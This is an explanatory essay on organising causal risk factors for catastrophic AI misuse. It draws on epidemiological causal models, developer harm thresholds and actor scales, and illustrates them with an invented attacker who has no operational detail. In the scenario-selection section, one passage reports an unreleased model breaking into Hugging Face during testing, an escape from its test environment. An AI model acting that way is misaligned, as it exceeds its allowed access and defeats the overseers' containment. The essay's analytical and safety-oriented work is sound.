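# How to organise the causal risk factors behind catastrophic AI misuse

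## What is being organised and what the result is for

Catastrophic AI misuse is mass harm that people cause on purpose with the help of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Developers and researchers most often name biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and large-scale manipulation as the dangers. Besides the AI system, each requires someone who wants to cause harm, knows enough to do it, obtains materials, uses the system and gets past any barriers. A causal framework sets out conditions like these and how they connect, so that people can see which ones to measure and which to change.

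In a hypothetical case, a man wants to kill as many people in his city as he can. He pays for a capable AI system and uses it all winter. It refuses some of his questions and answers others, and by spring he has a written plan that an expert would call sound. He then writes to a supplier, who asks for a business licence he does not have and turns down the order. He uses an inferior substitute, handles it badly and ends up with nothing that works. His sister, alarmed by the way he talks, calls the police, and nobody gets hurt.

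The man had the intent and the AI, but no single missing factor explains why his plan failed. If the supplier had sold to him, he would still have botched the work. If he had been skilled, he would still have had nothing proper to work with. Even with both, his sister's call might still have come in time. A better AI system that wrote a better plan would therefore have changed nothing. A system that could coach him through the handling would also have changed nothing as long as suppliers kept refusing people like him, but it could decide the outcome if suppliers grew careless. The AI's contribution therefore can't be assessed without specifying how it combines with the other conditions.

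### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call it malicious use in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They distinguish it from malfunction, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended, and from misalignment, an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. An accident is harm that nobody intended, whether from a malfunction or a careless user.

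The same technical event can be either misuse or an accident. People who download an AI model often train it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts this as misuse when a malicious actor does it to remove the model's safety features, and as an accident when a company's harmless data unintentionally weakens them. The resulting model may be the same in both cases, but deterrence and police work apply only to misuse.

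Misuse and misalignment also have different causes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the risk from autonomous misalignment as a function of seven variables and the risk from misuse as a function of four. The misuse function omits the system's autonomy, because a system can amplify a user's abilities without acting much on its own. The paper presents these variables as things to investigate, not as complete causal models, and warns that omitting a variable does not prove it irrelevant. Misuse can still involve autonomous systems, as when someone uses an AI agent to attack a target. If the agent goes further than he asked, he has still committed misuse, but the extra damage is a problem of misalignment and needs separate factors.

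### Hazard, risk and what the AI adds

Six terms recur throughout the subject. The examples continue the invented case.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Something with the potential to cause harm | An AI system can give competent advice on a dangerous procedure |
| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | One chance in a thousand each year of an attack that kills a thousand people |
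| Risk scenario | A stated sequence of causal steps from a source of danger to a harm | The system advises, the man buys and builds, nobody notices, people die |
| Baseline risk | The risk that exists without the AI system in question | The man works from a library and a search engine, and may still succeed |
| Uplift | The improvement in an actor's chance, speed or scale of success that the AI adds to the tools already available | With the system, planning takes him two months instead of a year |
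| Marginal risk | The risk the AI system adds to the baseline risk | The extra deaths to expect each year because people like him can use it |

Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as an event or activity, while *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) also counts a model capability as a hazard. The broader definition is more useful for misuse, because a dangerous capability can exist for years before anyone uses it to cause harm.

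Uplift and marginal risk are easily confused. Suppose that a hundred people attempt an attack in a decade, each with a one in a thousand chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.1. If an AI system doubles each person's chance and leads another hundred people to try because the task looks easier, the expected number rises to 0.4. The uplift to each attacker is twofold, but the risk is four times as high, and the marginal risk is 0.3 successful attacks per decade. An experiment that gave volunteers the AI system and timed their work could detect the doubling but not the additional attackers.

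The baseline for measuring marginal risk is hard to choose. Murray and colleagues use attackers who make little or no use of AI. Bengio and colleagues compare each new system with existing models as well as other technologies, so its baseline includes the risk that earlier models have already added. Tse and colleagues see a case for the second comparison, because a model adds little if it merely reproduces what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. They also concede that small increases, each acceptable by itself, can compound over successive releases. For example, if ten successive releases each increase the risk by five per cent, the total rises by about 63 per cent.

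Stricter wording makes the difficulty worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces one developer's policy, under which a model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Two rival models of equal ability could then both stay below the threshold, since neither is unique. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objected on similar grounds to the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, which covered only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have occurred without it. Kasirzadeh pointed out that a family of models might together exceed a risk level that each stays below, and that AI can contribute to a catastrophe through a long chain of other causes. Keeping a fixed baseline from before the models existed, alongside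 the moving one, answers part of this objection and takes little extra work.

### Correlates and causes

"Risk factor" is a slippery term. Bengio and colleagues apply it to any property or condition that can increase the likelihood or severity of harm, such as poor cybersecurity that lets malicious actors obtain an AI system. Medicine has had longer to find out what goes wrong when people use the term loosely. Kraemer, Kazdin and Offord (1997) complained that researchers used "risk factor", and above all "cause", so inconsistently that they misled both research and policy, and they set out stricter definitions. *How Do Risk Factors Work Together?* (2001), a later article with Kraemer as lead author, gives the definitions in a line each:

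- A correlate is a measure somehow associated with the outcome.
- A risk factor is a correlate that researchers have shown to precede the outcome.
- A causal risk factor is a risk factor that, when changed, is shown to change the outcome.

In this medical usage, risk means only probability, regardless of severity. Kazdin, Kraemer and Kessler (1997) treat the terms as levels of understanding that research on a problem reaches in sequence.

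Suppose the police find that most people they arrest for planning attacks own a certain manual. Ownership is then a correlate of planning attacks, and it is also a risk factor if the suspects bought the manual before they began to plan. It is a causal risk factor if there are fewer plots when shops stop selling the manual. If plots continue at the old rate, the buyers were people already drawn to violence, and ownership is what *How Do Risk Factors Work Together?* calls a proxy risk factor. The paper's example is socioeconomic status, which might predict a childhood disorder only because it goes along with access to health care and education.

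Proxies can be useful. Schooling and Jones (2018) explain in *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"* that predictors help identify the people an intervention should target, while causes are what the intervention should change. Police could sensibly watch the manual's buyers even if banning the manual would achieve nothing.

Records of AI use make it easy to mistake a correlate for a cause. As chatbots become an everyday tool, more attackers will have consulted one, whether or not it helped them. A chat log in a case file is therefore evidence of a correlate, perhaps a risk factor. To show that the AI system was a cause, an investigator has to argue what the attempt would have looked like without it.

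Kraemer and colleagues based every definition on documented evidence and ruled out hypotheses and beliefs. Research on catastrophic misuse can hardly ever meet that standard, because mass attacks are rare and no one will run a controlled trial that gives would-be attackers an AI system. A framework for misuse therefore has to define a causal risk factor more weakly, as a condition that, if changed, *would* change the probability or severity of the harm. This definition is reasonable provided the framework marks how good the evidence for each factor is. It could do so with the label "putative", which *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, a systematic review of extremism research, applies to a factor that correlates with the outcome in the expected direction when nobody has established which came first. According to the review, such factors can still inform policy where nothing stronger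 exists.

Without labels of this kind, writers slip back into making causal claims. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of 66 medical articles, found the term "risk factor" in 59 of them. Some authors avoided openly causal language, as journals often ask, but still discussed their risk factors as targets for intervention.

### What a list leaves out

Most accounts of AI misuse begin by listing factors such as intent, skill, materials, access and weak defences. *How Do Risk Factors Work Together?* states that accumulating risk factors and counting or scoring them does little to explain a disorder or to show when and how to intervene.

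A list of risk factors does not show whether an attack needs all of them or only one, and this matters even with two factors. If each has a 10% chance of being present, independently of the other, an attack that needs both is possible in 1% of cases, and removing either factor prevents it. An attack that needs only one is possible in 19% of cases, and removing one factor still leaves 10%. Some attacks combine both kinds of requirement. In a cyber example from Murray and colleagues, an intruder needs both access to a network and malicious code to run there, but can gain access either by deceiving staff or by exploiting a flaw in the system.

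One person can also supply a factor that another lacks. Tse and colleagues sort the potential abusers of a downloadable model into four tiers, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like the developer's own. Ordinary users look harmless when each tier is scored separately, because they cannot remove the safeguards from a large model. But a professional team can remove them once and publish the result for anyone to download, so ordinary users no longer need the skill to do it themselves.

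A list is also a poor guide to testing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an expert consensus statement from April 2026, which warned that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. That may well be right, but expertise is only one factor. How far the risk has risen depends on whether a lack of expertise was what held people back, or whether something else would have stopped them anyway, as with the man and his supplier. Tse and colleagues focus on "bottleneck capabilities", whose presence or absence most directly determines whether a harm can happen. Identifying them requires a view of the whole path. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds that much of the discussion lacks concrete paths from hazard to harm. He proposes describing each risk along seven dimensions, including intent, and then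 mapping its progress step by step.

One advantage of a list is that it is hard to over-interpret. Murray and colleagues admit that breaking an attack into fine steps will miss some real routes, which an expert's rough overall judgement might have covered. A neat diagram that omits one of these routes can mislead readers more than a list would.

### Who uses a framework, and for which decision

Developers have to decide whether to release a model and in what form. Tse and colleagues offer three outcomes for a model whose weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) would be downloadable: full release, restricted or staged release, and suspension. The decision needs care because weights can't be recalled once others have copied them. They report that vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, then access was broadened, and the weights were released last.

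Evaluators, who test models inside companies or in public institutes, have to decide what to test next. Murray and colleagues would prioritise tests whose results could most change the risk estimate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes three stages of evidence that Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry proposed in 2024: whether a system can do the harmful thing, how well it does it, and whether anyone is using it that way. A framework shows which stages of evidence exist for each step of an attack, which also helps policymakers judge alarming headlines.

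Regulators decide how much risk is too much. Murray and colleagues note that company safety frameworks base their thresholds on what models can do, but that capabilities are only the source of the risk. In aviation, by contrast, the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Writing a similar rule for AI misuse requires an argument that leads from a capability to an amount of harm.

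Security analysts in governments, companies and infrastructure operators choose where to put guards, checks and money. In the invented case, they would compare stricter licence checks at suppliers with a phone line for worried relatives. An AI developer using the same framework could do neither, but could change what the system refuses. So it helps to record next to each factor who can change it.

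### The order of work

Murray and colleagues work in six steps: they choose scenarios, break them into parts, estimate the baseline, pick indicators such as test scores, estimate the uplift and combine the results. That order suits a team that already knows what sort of factors it is dealing with. Building a framework from the beginning takes a few more steps:

1. Fix the scope, meaning the harm, how severe it must be to count, and who would cause it. Skill may be scarce for a lone attacker and plentiful for a state.
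2. Say what kind of cause each factor is, in particular whether the harm can happen without it.
3. Choose categories that keep distinct factors apart and leave no large gap between them.
4. Gather evidence from past attacks, including failed ones, on what helped and what hindered.
5. Connect the factors in a causal model that shows which must occur together and which are alternatives.
6. Estimate how much each factor matters, first without the AI system and then with it.
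7. Check the result against cases and experts that played no part in building it.
8. Use it to choose tests and preventive measures.

The steps overlap in practice. A past case may reveal a factor that fits no category, which means changing the categories. But estimates should not come before the connections between factors. A probability for "skill" means little until it is clear whether attackers need to be skilled themselves or can rely on someone else's skill.

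## Setting the outcome, the actor and the scenarios

Whether an attack requires AI depends on the outcome and the actor, so an analyst has to fix both before answering. Suppose the man in the invented case could never have written a sound plan by himself. His attack could not have succeeded without the AI system's help, which makes that help a necessary condition. A government weapons programme with the same aim would not need the help, because it employs people who write such plans for a living. The man would not need a plan either if he only wanted to kill one or two people, because ordinary violence takes no expert advice.

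OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks from its models, applies a similar test. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if, among other things, the harm is "net new", meaning that it could not be caused at that scale, by that actor or for that cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. A mass poisoning by a novice can pass this test even if several states could already carry one out.

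An actor who could manage without AI may still gain from it. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on which capabilities should trigger strong safeguards, Karnofsky (2024) considers governments that develop weapons in secret. They could find it easier and less risky to work with AI than to recruit top scientists. Because the system gives the government secrecy rather than the skill it gives the novice, it belongs under a different factor in each actor's list.

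### How many deaths, how many dollars

In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) already included the financial threshold but gave the human toll only as "many individuals". In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still applied the existing framework to its Astra model.

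The lower bar comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI's definition includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI uses this definition for both "catastrophic" risk under the Californian law and "systemic" risk under EU law. OpenAI (2026) still calls the older policy the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

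Other developers have not settled on a figure either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, found no standard numerical definition in its 2025 report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, and gave tens of billions of dollars as the rough scale. For comparison, the report cites the British government's National Risk Register, which defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage.

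Karnofsky also considers probability, looking for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion, or both. In principle, he would set the bar so that safeguards prevent more expected damage than they cause, counting the benefits lost when a useful system is delayed or restricted. (He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.) His reasoning implies that the right bar depends on the decision. Halting a model's development is expensive and calls for a high bar, while a licence check at a supplier may be worthwhile for much smaller harms.

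| Source | Harm to people | Economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, 2023 | Severe harm or death of "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026 | More than 50 deaths in one incident | $1 billion in one incident |
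| UK National Risk Register, cited by the Frontier Model Forum | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds |
| Karnofsky, 2024 | No figure | More than $100 billion, or more than $10 billion if substantially likely |

These thresholds differ enough to classify the same attack differently. NotPetya, a cyberattack in 2017, cost about $10 billion by an estimate that Karnofsky cites. If someone used AI to repeat it, the damage would be ten times OpenAI's lower threshold and right at Karnofsky's lower figure. It would still fall far short of the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*, since an attack would have to cost about twenty times as much to reach even $200 billion.

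OpenAI's higher bar also raises the financial threshold proportionally more than the death threshold. If "thousands" starts at 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, the death threshold is forty times that of the lower bar and the financial threshold two hundred times. As the bar rises, cyberattacks, which mostly cause financial losses, therefore stop qualifying sooner than attacks that kill.

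Some harms can't be measured in deaths or dollars. Karnofsky could not put a dollar value on the manipulation of an election, or on the theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management, whose most important effect was arguably the damage to American covert operations in China. A framework that counts only deaths and dollars will unintentionally leave such harms out. One that covers them should describe each harm directly, for example as an election whose result the public no longer accepts.

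### What a higher bar does to the list

If the outcome is set at 50 deaths, few conditions are necessary for it. People have killed that many with ordinary weapons and no special training, so neither expertise nor AI is necessary. There are also many routes to the outcome, and a factor that is essential on one may be irrelevant on another.

Most of those routes cannot cause thousands of deaths. An attacker aiming for that scale needs a way to reach a great many people, and usually more material, more skill and more time undetected. Conditions that were only helpful at a smaller scale become necessary, and the AI system's contribution to each starts to matter.

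At a still higher damage threshold, the outcome also depends on how defenders respond. Karnofsky gives the example of an AI system that is very good at fraud. Early cases might lead banks to invest in better detection, perhaps with the same kind of AI, before the losses grew very large. Losses would reach $100 billion only if the banks reacted slowly. The speed of the response would hardly matter for a $1 billion fraud, which might succeed before anyone had time to react.

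The period over which harm is counted also affects the list of risk factors. Karnofsky imagines exploits like those behind NotPetya becoming far more common, with damage in the tens of billions of dollars a year. An AI system that lets criminals run a thousand times as many small attacks could cause that much damage without any single attack reaching $1 billion. The number of attacks could then be the largest factor if the threshold applies to annual damage, but would look unimportant if it applies to single incidents.

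A lower death threshold gives analysts more evidence, because more past attacks have killed at least 50 people than at least 5,000. Analysts can list the risk factors at both thresholds and mark those whose status changes. Lessons from smaller attacks carry over best to larger ones for the unmarked factors.

### Scales of actors

"Malicious actor" can mean a teenager or an intelligence service, so analysts use scales. RAND, an American research organisation, sorts offensive cyber operations into five classes, which Murray and colleagues summarise as running from amateur attempts by hobbyist hackers (OC1) to top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable states (OC5). The classes apply to operations rather than organisations. Even a leading state can't give every operation top priority, so its routine operations may belong in a lower class.

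A single scale for ranking actors has to combine skill, money, time and priority, which don't always go together. A wealthy sect with no trained members, for example, has no obvious place between the hobbyist and the state. AI could matter more to the sect than to a poorer group of professionals, because the sect lacks the advice AI could give. It is safer to record these resources separately and use the actor's class only as a label.

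Labels such as "novice" and "nonexpert" need definitions. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Karnofsky's nonexpert has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep expertise in the field. A history graduate fits Karnofsky's description but not OpenAI's. An experiment with biology students is therefore weak evidence of what the history graduate could do, even if both labels seem to describe a beginner.

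The number of people in each class matters as well. Karnofsky notes that few people have the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still also want to. Suppose that one adult in 10,000 has the expertise, one in 100,000 wants to develop such a weapon, and the two are independent. Among a billion adults, one person has both the expertise and the desire. If an AI system could supply the expertise to anyone with a degree, and one adult in five has a degree, the number rises to 2,000. These people would still need to obtain materials and avoid discovery. No similar increase is possible among states, because there are only about 200 of them.

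How well a barrier works also depends on who is trying to get past it. Karnofsky expects that safeguards against misuse by state programmes might have to withstand concerted attempts to manipulate the model or steal its weights. A refusal that stops the man in the invented case might only delay a government. In a list of factors, the entry "working safeguards" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which actor they stop.

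### Crossing actor, target and vector

Many attacks are still possible once the outcome and the actors are clear. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to look for them. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that causes a market crash, and ask how AI might enable it. They can also start from what a model can do and ask how someone might misuse it. The first approach can miss new kinds of attack, and the second can produce attacks that would never do much damage, so the Forum recommends combining them.

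Murray and colleagues have a more systematic procedure, which they developed for cyberattacks. They describe each scenario by three things:

- The **actor** turns a hazard into a harmful event. For this they use RAND's five classes.
- The **target** suffers the harm. Here they take lists of critical sectors from government agencies in the United States and Britain, including finance, healthcare, transport and defence.
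- The **vector** is the type of attack. They start from work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who drew on more than 12,000 real incidents.

Crossing the three lists gives 560 combinations, or 112 pairs of target and vector for each class of actor. Nobody could model them all in detail, since one model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues first keep scenarios that are historically common and typical of the actor, adding a few novel elements for variety. They then remove implausible combinations. Hobbyists, for example, don't usually attack well-guarded defence targets.

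The next choice depends on how AI would help the attacker. It may raise his capability, so that he succeeds at something he could not do before, or his throughput, so that he makes many more attempts. It may also make possible a novel attack, such as one that overwhelms a previously sufficient defence by the pace and breadth of its attempts. Murray and colleagues make sure the final set covers all three, and they check their choices with cyber experts.

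The invented case illustrates the third criterion. An AI system that only improved the man's plan would raise his capability, while one that let him approach 500 suppliers in a week instead of five would raise his throughput, and he would need only one of the 500 to be careless. An analyst who looked only at the quality of the plan would miss the increase in throughput.

For catastrophic misuse, it is better to reorder the procedure by first removing every combination that could not reach the chosen bar even if it succeeded, and only then considering past frequency. Murray and colleagues want scenarios that represent a large part of the risk in a domain, and common attacks are a sensible place to find them. But most common attacks are small, so filtering by past frequency first could remove the rare combinations that matter most before anyone assesses how bad they would be. In biology, there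 have been so few attacks that the historical filter is of little use anyway.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards familiar scenarios. They mention possibilities such as an AI agent, as a new kind of actor, attacking autonomous vehicles, but argue that such novelties make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That was a reasonable judgment in December 2025, but an example of the new actor soon appeared. By August 2026, Constantin had reported that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. This was an escape from a test rather than misuse, but a list of actors that included only people would not have covered it. Any list chosen for a 12-month horizon should be reviewed at the end of that period.

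### Where the selection goes wrong

Vivid scenarios attract more attention than they deserve. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely, since all the details must come true. A story with five independent details, each with a 50% chance, has about a 3% chance of happening as told. Analysts can guard against favouring vivid scenarios by writing every scenario in the same plain form, with an actor, a target, a vector, a level of harm and a time period. If a favourite scenario looks no more probable or damaging than the others in that form, there is no special reason to include it.

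Ease of measurement can also distort the choice. OpenAI closely tracks a risk only if it is measurable and its harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Those rules are defensible for a company deciding where to apply its strictest safeguards, but a causal framework that copies the resulting list will omit slow harms and harms that have no good test, such as the gradual manipulation of public opinion.

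State actors are the most serious omission. OpenAI's tiers for chemical and biological risk mention novices and experts but never states, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that developers concentrate on actors with few resources. The usual reason is that AI helps those actors most. But a small improvement can matter more when the possible harm is larger. Suppose AI doubles a novice's yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, from 0.1% to 0.2%. That adds one expected death a year. If it raises a state's yearly chance of killing a million people by a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.11%, it adds 100 expected deaths a year.

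Secrecy makes the omission harder to fix. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and presumably much of the evidence on other state programmes is secret too. Karnofsky still includes states, with separate entries for moderately resourced programmes in weapons development and in cyber operations. An analyst without access to secret evidence can at least keep a row for states and mark it "not assessed", so that readers don't mistake the gap for a low risk.

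The last mistake is to treat one scenario as the whole risk. Murray and colleagues cite estimates by Righetti and Halstead of how much the chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise if AI enabled more science undergraduates to make certain pathogens. Such an estimate is useful because it specifies the actor and outcome, but this also means it leaves out small groups, states and every other type of attack. If this scenario made up a fifth of the biological risk, a regulator who accepted one catastrophe every 1,000 years from all biological misuse could accept only one every 5,000 years from this scenario. Murray and colleagues call for this conversion before a scenario is compared with a limit on total risk. The estimate of the scenario's share is often little better than a guess, but skipping the conversion amounts to assuming that the share is 100%.

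## Stating what kind of cause each factor is

Once an analyst has settled the outcome and the actor, they can ask about each factor what would happen without it. The attack might be impossible, possible only by another route, or just less likely to work.

A **necessary condition** is one that must be present for the outcome to occur. The man in the invented case could do nothing without materials, so materials were a necessary condition. A **sufficient set** is a group of conditions that together produce the outcome. A **contributing component** is a condition needed within one sufficient set but not in every one. Most things people call causes are contributing components.

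### The short-circuit and the sprinkler

The philosopher Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagined experts who blame a house fire on an electrical short-circuit. They mean that the short-circuit, flammable material nearby and the lack of a sprinkler in the right place were together enough to cause the fire, and that the other conditions would not have been enough without the short-circuit. The short-circuit would not have been enough by itself either, and something else, such as an overturned oil stove, could have started the fire instead.

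Mackie called a cause of this sort an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The sufficient condition must be minimal, meaning that it would no longer be sufficient if any part were removed. He wrote all the ways a fire can start as a formula such as "ABC or DEF or GHI", where each group of letters is one way and each letter is a condition it requires. Engineers use the same logic in fault trees, where they call these groups minimal cut sets.

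A condition that appears in every group is necessary. In Mackie's example, nobody gets yellow fever without the virus, though people who are immune can have it and stay well. He still counted such a condition as an INUS condition, but it is simpler to reserve "contributing component" for conditions that appear in only some groups, so that no factor has two labels.

What counts as the cause depends on the comparison. If a man develops skin cancer and we compare him with his earlier self, the cause may be a dose of radiation. If we compare him with other men who received the same dose, the cause has to be something else, perhaps his constitution. Mackie calls the range of cases being compared the causal field. People arguing about AI often switch fields without saying so. Among people who all use the same chatbot, the chatbot can't be the reason one of them became an attacker, but it may be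 the reason his attack worked when it would have failed ten years earlier. Two commentators who disagree about whether "AI caused it" may just be making different comparisons.

### From one fire to many attacks

Mackie began with a single fire, but a risk analyst has to consider many possible attacks, which could succeed in different ways. Rothman (1976), in *Causes*, gave epidemiologists a model that suits this task. In this model, a sufficient cause is a complete mechanism made up of component causes, and a disease typically has several such mechanisms.

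Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, illustrate the model with heart attacks. In a younger woman, the components may include oral contraceptives and smoking. An older man with neither may have a heart attack because of diabetes and high blood pressure. If smoking is a component of the woman's sufficient cause, quitting would disable that mechanism, even if her doctors never identify the other components.

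In this model, the strength of a cause depends on how common the other components are (Rothman and Greenland, 2005, *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*). Suppose an AI system gives attackers a sound plan that works only if a supplier skips the licence check. If one supplier in ten skips it, the plan works for about one attacker in ten. If suppliers become stricter and only one in a hundred skips it, the plan works for one attacker in a hundred, even though the AI system would get the same score on a test of planning.

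### Why the shares add up to 300%

Suppose a certain kind of mass attack can succeed in only two ways. On the AI route, someone who wants to cause mass harm (A) gets advice from an AI system (B) and buys from a supplier that doesn't check licences (C). On the insider route, someone with the same aim (A) has expert training (D) and a job with access to the materials (E). Each set of factors, {A, B, C} and {A, D, E}, is enough for an attack to succeed. Of every 100 successful attacks, 60 follow the AI route and 40 the insider route.

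| Factor | Routes that need it | Attacks prevented by removing it |
|---|---|---|
| A: someone who wants mass harm | Both | 100% |
| B: advice from an AI system | AI route | 60% |
| C: a supplier that doesn't check licences | AI route | 60% |
| D: expert training | Insider route | 40% |
| E: a job with access to materials | Insider route | 40% |

The last column adds up to 300% because every attack has three components and counts once for each, since removing any one of them would have prevented it. Removing the AI advice would prevent 60% of attacks, and licence checks would prevent the same 60%, so the share left for all other factors is not simply 40%. There is therefore no single figure for the share of the risk that is due to AI.

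Dividing the credit for each attack equally among its components would make the shares add up to 100%, but each share would depend on how the analyst counts the components. AI advice would get 20% at first. If a colleague then split the supplier's failure into two conditions, not checking licences and not reporting odd orders, the AI route would have four components and the AI's share would fall to 15%, even though the attacks hadn't changed. Removing the AI advice would still prevent 60% of them.

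Epidemiologists know this problem well. In hypothetical figures from Rothman and Greenland, people who both smoke and drink get head and neck cancer at a rate of 12 cases per 100,000 a year. The rate would be 3 if they didn't smoke and 4 if they didn't drink. Smoking therefore accounts for 75% of their cases and drinking for 67%, which add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland also describe how some critics responded to a 1970s paper that attributed up to 40% of cancer to exposures at work. The critics argued that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most of the 100%. The same fallacy in the invented example would be to argue that because careless suppliers explain 60% of attacks, AI can explain at most 40%.

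The mistake persists. Krieger (2017), in *Health equity and the fallacy of treating causes of population health*, found it in several high-profile public health works, although clear refutations go back 80 years.

Unlike single factors, whole routes can be given shares that add up to 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this by calculating weights for classes of sufficient causes. In the example, the weights would be 60% for the AI route and 40% for the insider route. It is fair to report that 60% of attacks involved AI advice, but not to divide that 60% between the AI and the supplier.

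A factor can also look unimportant because everyone has it. Rothman and Greenland describe a trait called yellow shanks, which appears only in fowl that have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and considers it genetic. Another farmer keeps only that strain, varies the feed and attributes the trait to diet. Similarly, in a country where everyone had a capable AI system, differences between suppliers could seem to explain why some attackers succeeded, and the AI would seem irrelevant.

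The choice of outcome can determine how important a factor appears. Counting only cases of AI misuse excludes the insider route and makes AI a factor in 100% of cases by definition. To learn how much AI matters, the analyst also has to count attacks made without it. Intent is likewise present in 100% of cases by definition, since misuse is deliberate, but knowing this doesn't help anyone reduce the number of people who want to cause mass harm.

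The percentages in the table also assume that no attacker completes both sets. Suzuki (2025) notes in *Unraveling Causality* that one person may be at risk of several sufficient causes at once. Suppose 20 of the 60 attackers on the AI route also had the training and the job. Removing the AI advice would then prevent only 40 attacks, because those 20 people could have managed without it. Mackie discusses a barn that catches fire when lightning and a burning cigarette hit the straw at the same moment. He thinks the ordinary idea of a cause does not clearly settle such cases. Preventing an attack by someone who has both routes still requires blocking both.

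### Factors that only shift the odds

If an AI system cuts the man's planning from a year to two months, his sister has less time to notice and he has less time to lose heart. He doesn't strictly need the extra speed, since he could take the year. Speed is therefore a **facilitating factor**, which makes an attack more likely to be tried or to succeed without being required for it. An **obstructive factor**, such as the sister's alertness, makes an attack less likely to be tried or to succeed.

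Whether a factor shifts the odds or is a strict condition depends partly on how much the analyst knows. Suppose the sister would have called the police in the sixth month. Fast planning was then essential for this man, because a year-long project would have ended in his arrest. For a man with no sister, it might have made no difference. An analyst who knew every attacker's circumstances could include speed in some sufficient sets and leave it out of others. Without that knowledge, the analyst can say only that speed raises the success rate overall. Suzuki explains that epidemiologists face the same ignorance and usually include an unspecified component in their model of a sufficient cause. Outcomes that seem random may depend on this unknown component.

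| Kind of factor | Effect of removing it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition | No attack succeeds by any route | Materials |
| Contributing component | One route closes and others stay open | A careless supplier |
| Facilitating factor | The same routes stay open, with fewer attempts or successes | Faster planning |
| Obstructive factor | There are more attempts or successes | An alert sister |

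Some facts fit the table in two ways, depending on the wording. "The supplier checks licences" is an obstructive factor, while "the supplier doesn't check licences" is a component of the AI route. In Mackie's house fire example, the lack of a sprinkler is likewise one of the conditions. A framework should use only one wording for each fact, because listing both counts it twice.

### When expert skill stops being necessary

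If a lone attacker aims at an outcome that ordinary violence can't produce and has nobody to help him, every sufficient set includes his own expert skill, so that skill is necessary. If he then finds a specialist who is willing to join him, his own skill, though unchanged, becomes a contributing component, because the attack can now go ahead without it. An AI system that gives equally good advice adds another alternative. If S is the attacker's skill, R the recruited specialist, V the AI's advice and M everything else he needs, the formula grows from "SM" to "SM or RM or VM".

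Expertise from *some* source remains necessary throughout, but such a broad category isn't very informative. Rothman and Greenland make a similar point about the claim that environmental factors cause 90% of cancer. If "environment" means everything that isn't genetic, the right figure is 100%, for cancer and for every other disease. It is more useful to record the general need for expertise and then list the ways an attacker could meet it, since a safeguard can usually block only some of them.

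How much skill AI advice can replace depends on what "skill" includes. The man in the invented case had a sound plan but handled his materials badly. If an AI system can supply the planning but not the handling, planning skill is no longer necessary, though handling skill still is. A single entry for "expertise" would hide this difference, which matters to any developer who argues that a system is safe because it lacks some capability.

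Substitutes also change what a safeguard can achieve. Mackie considers two criminals, Smith and Jones, whose boss would have sent other people to commit the crime if they had not. Mackie still counts their actions as its cause. Suppose an attacker uses an AI system but has a specialist waiting in case it refuses. An investigator would be right to name the AI's advice as a cause of the attack. But a refusal would not have prevented the attack, so this case should add nothing to an estimate of the value of refusals.

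### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

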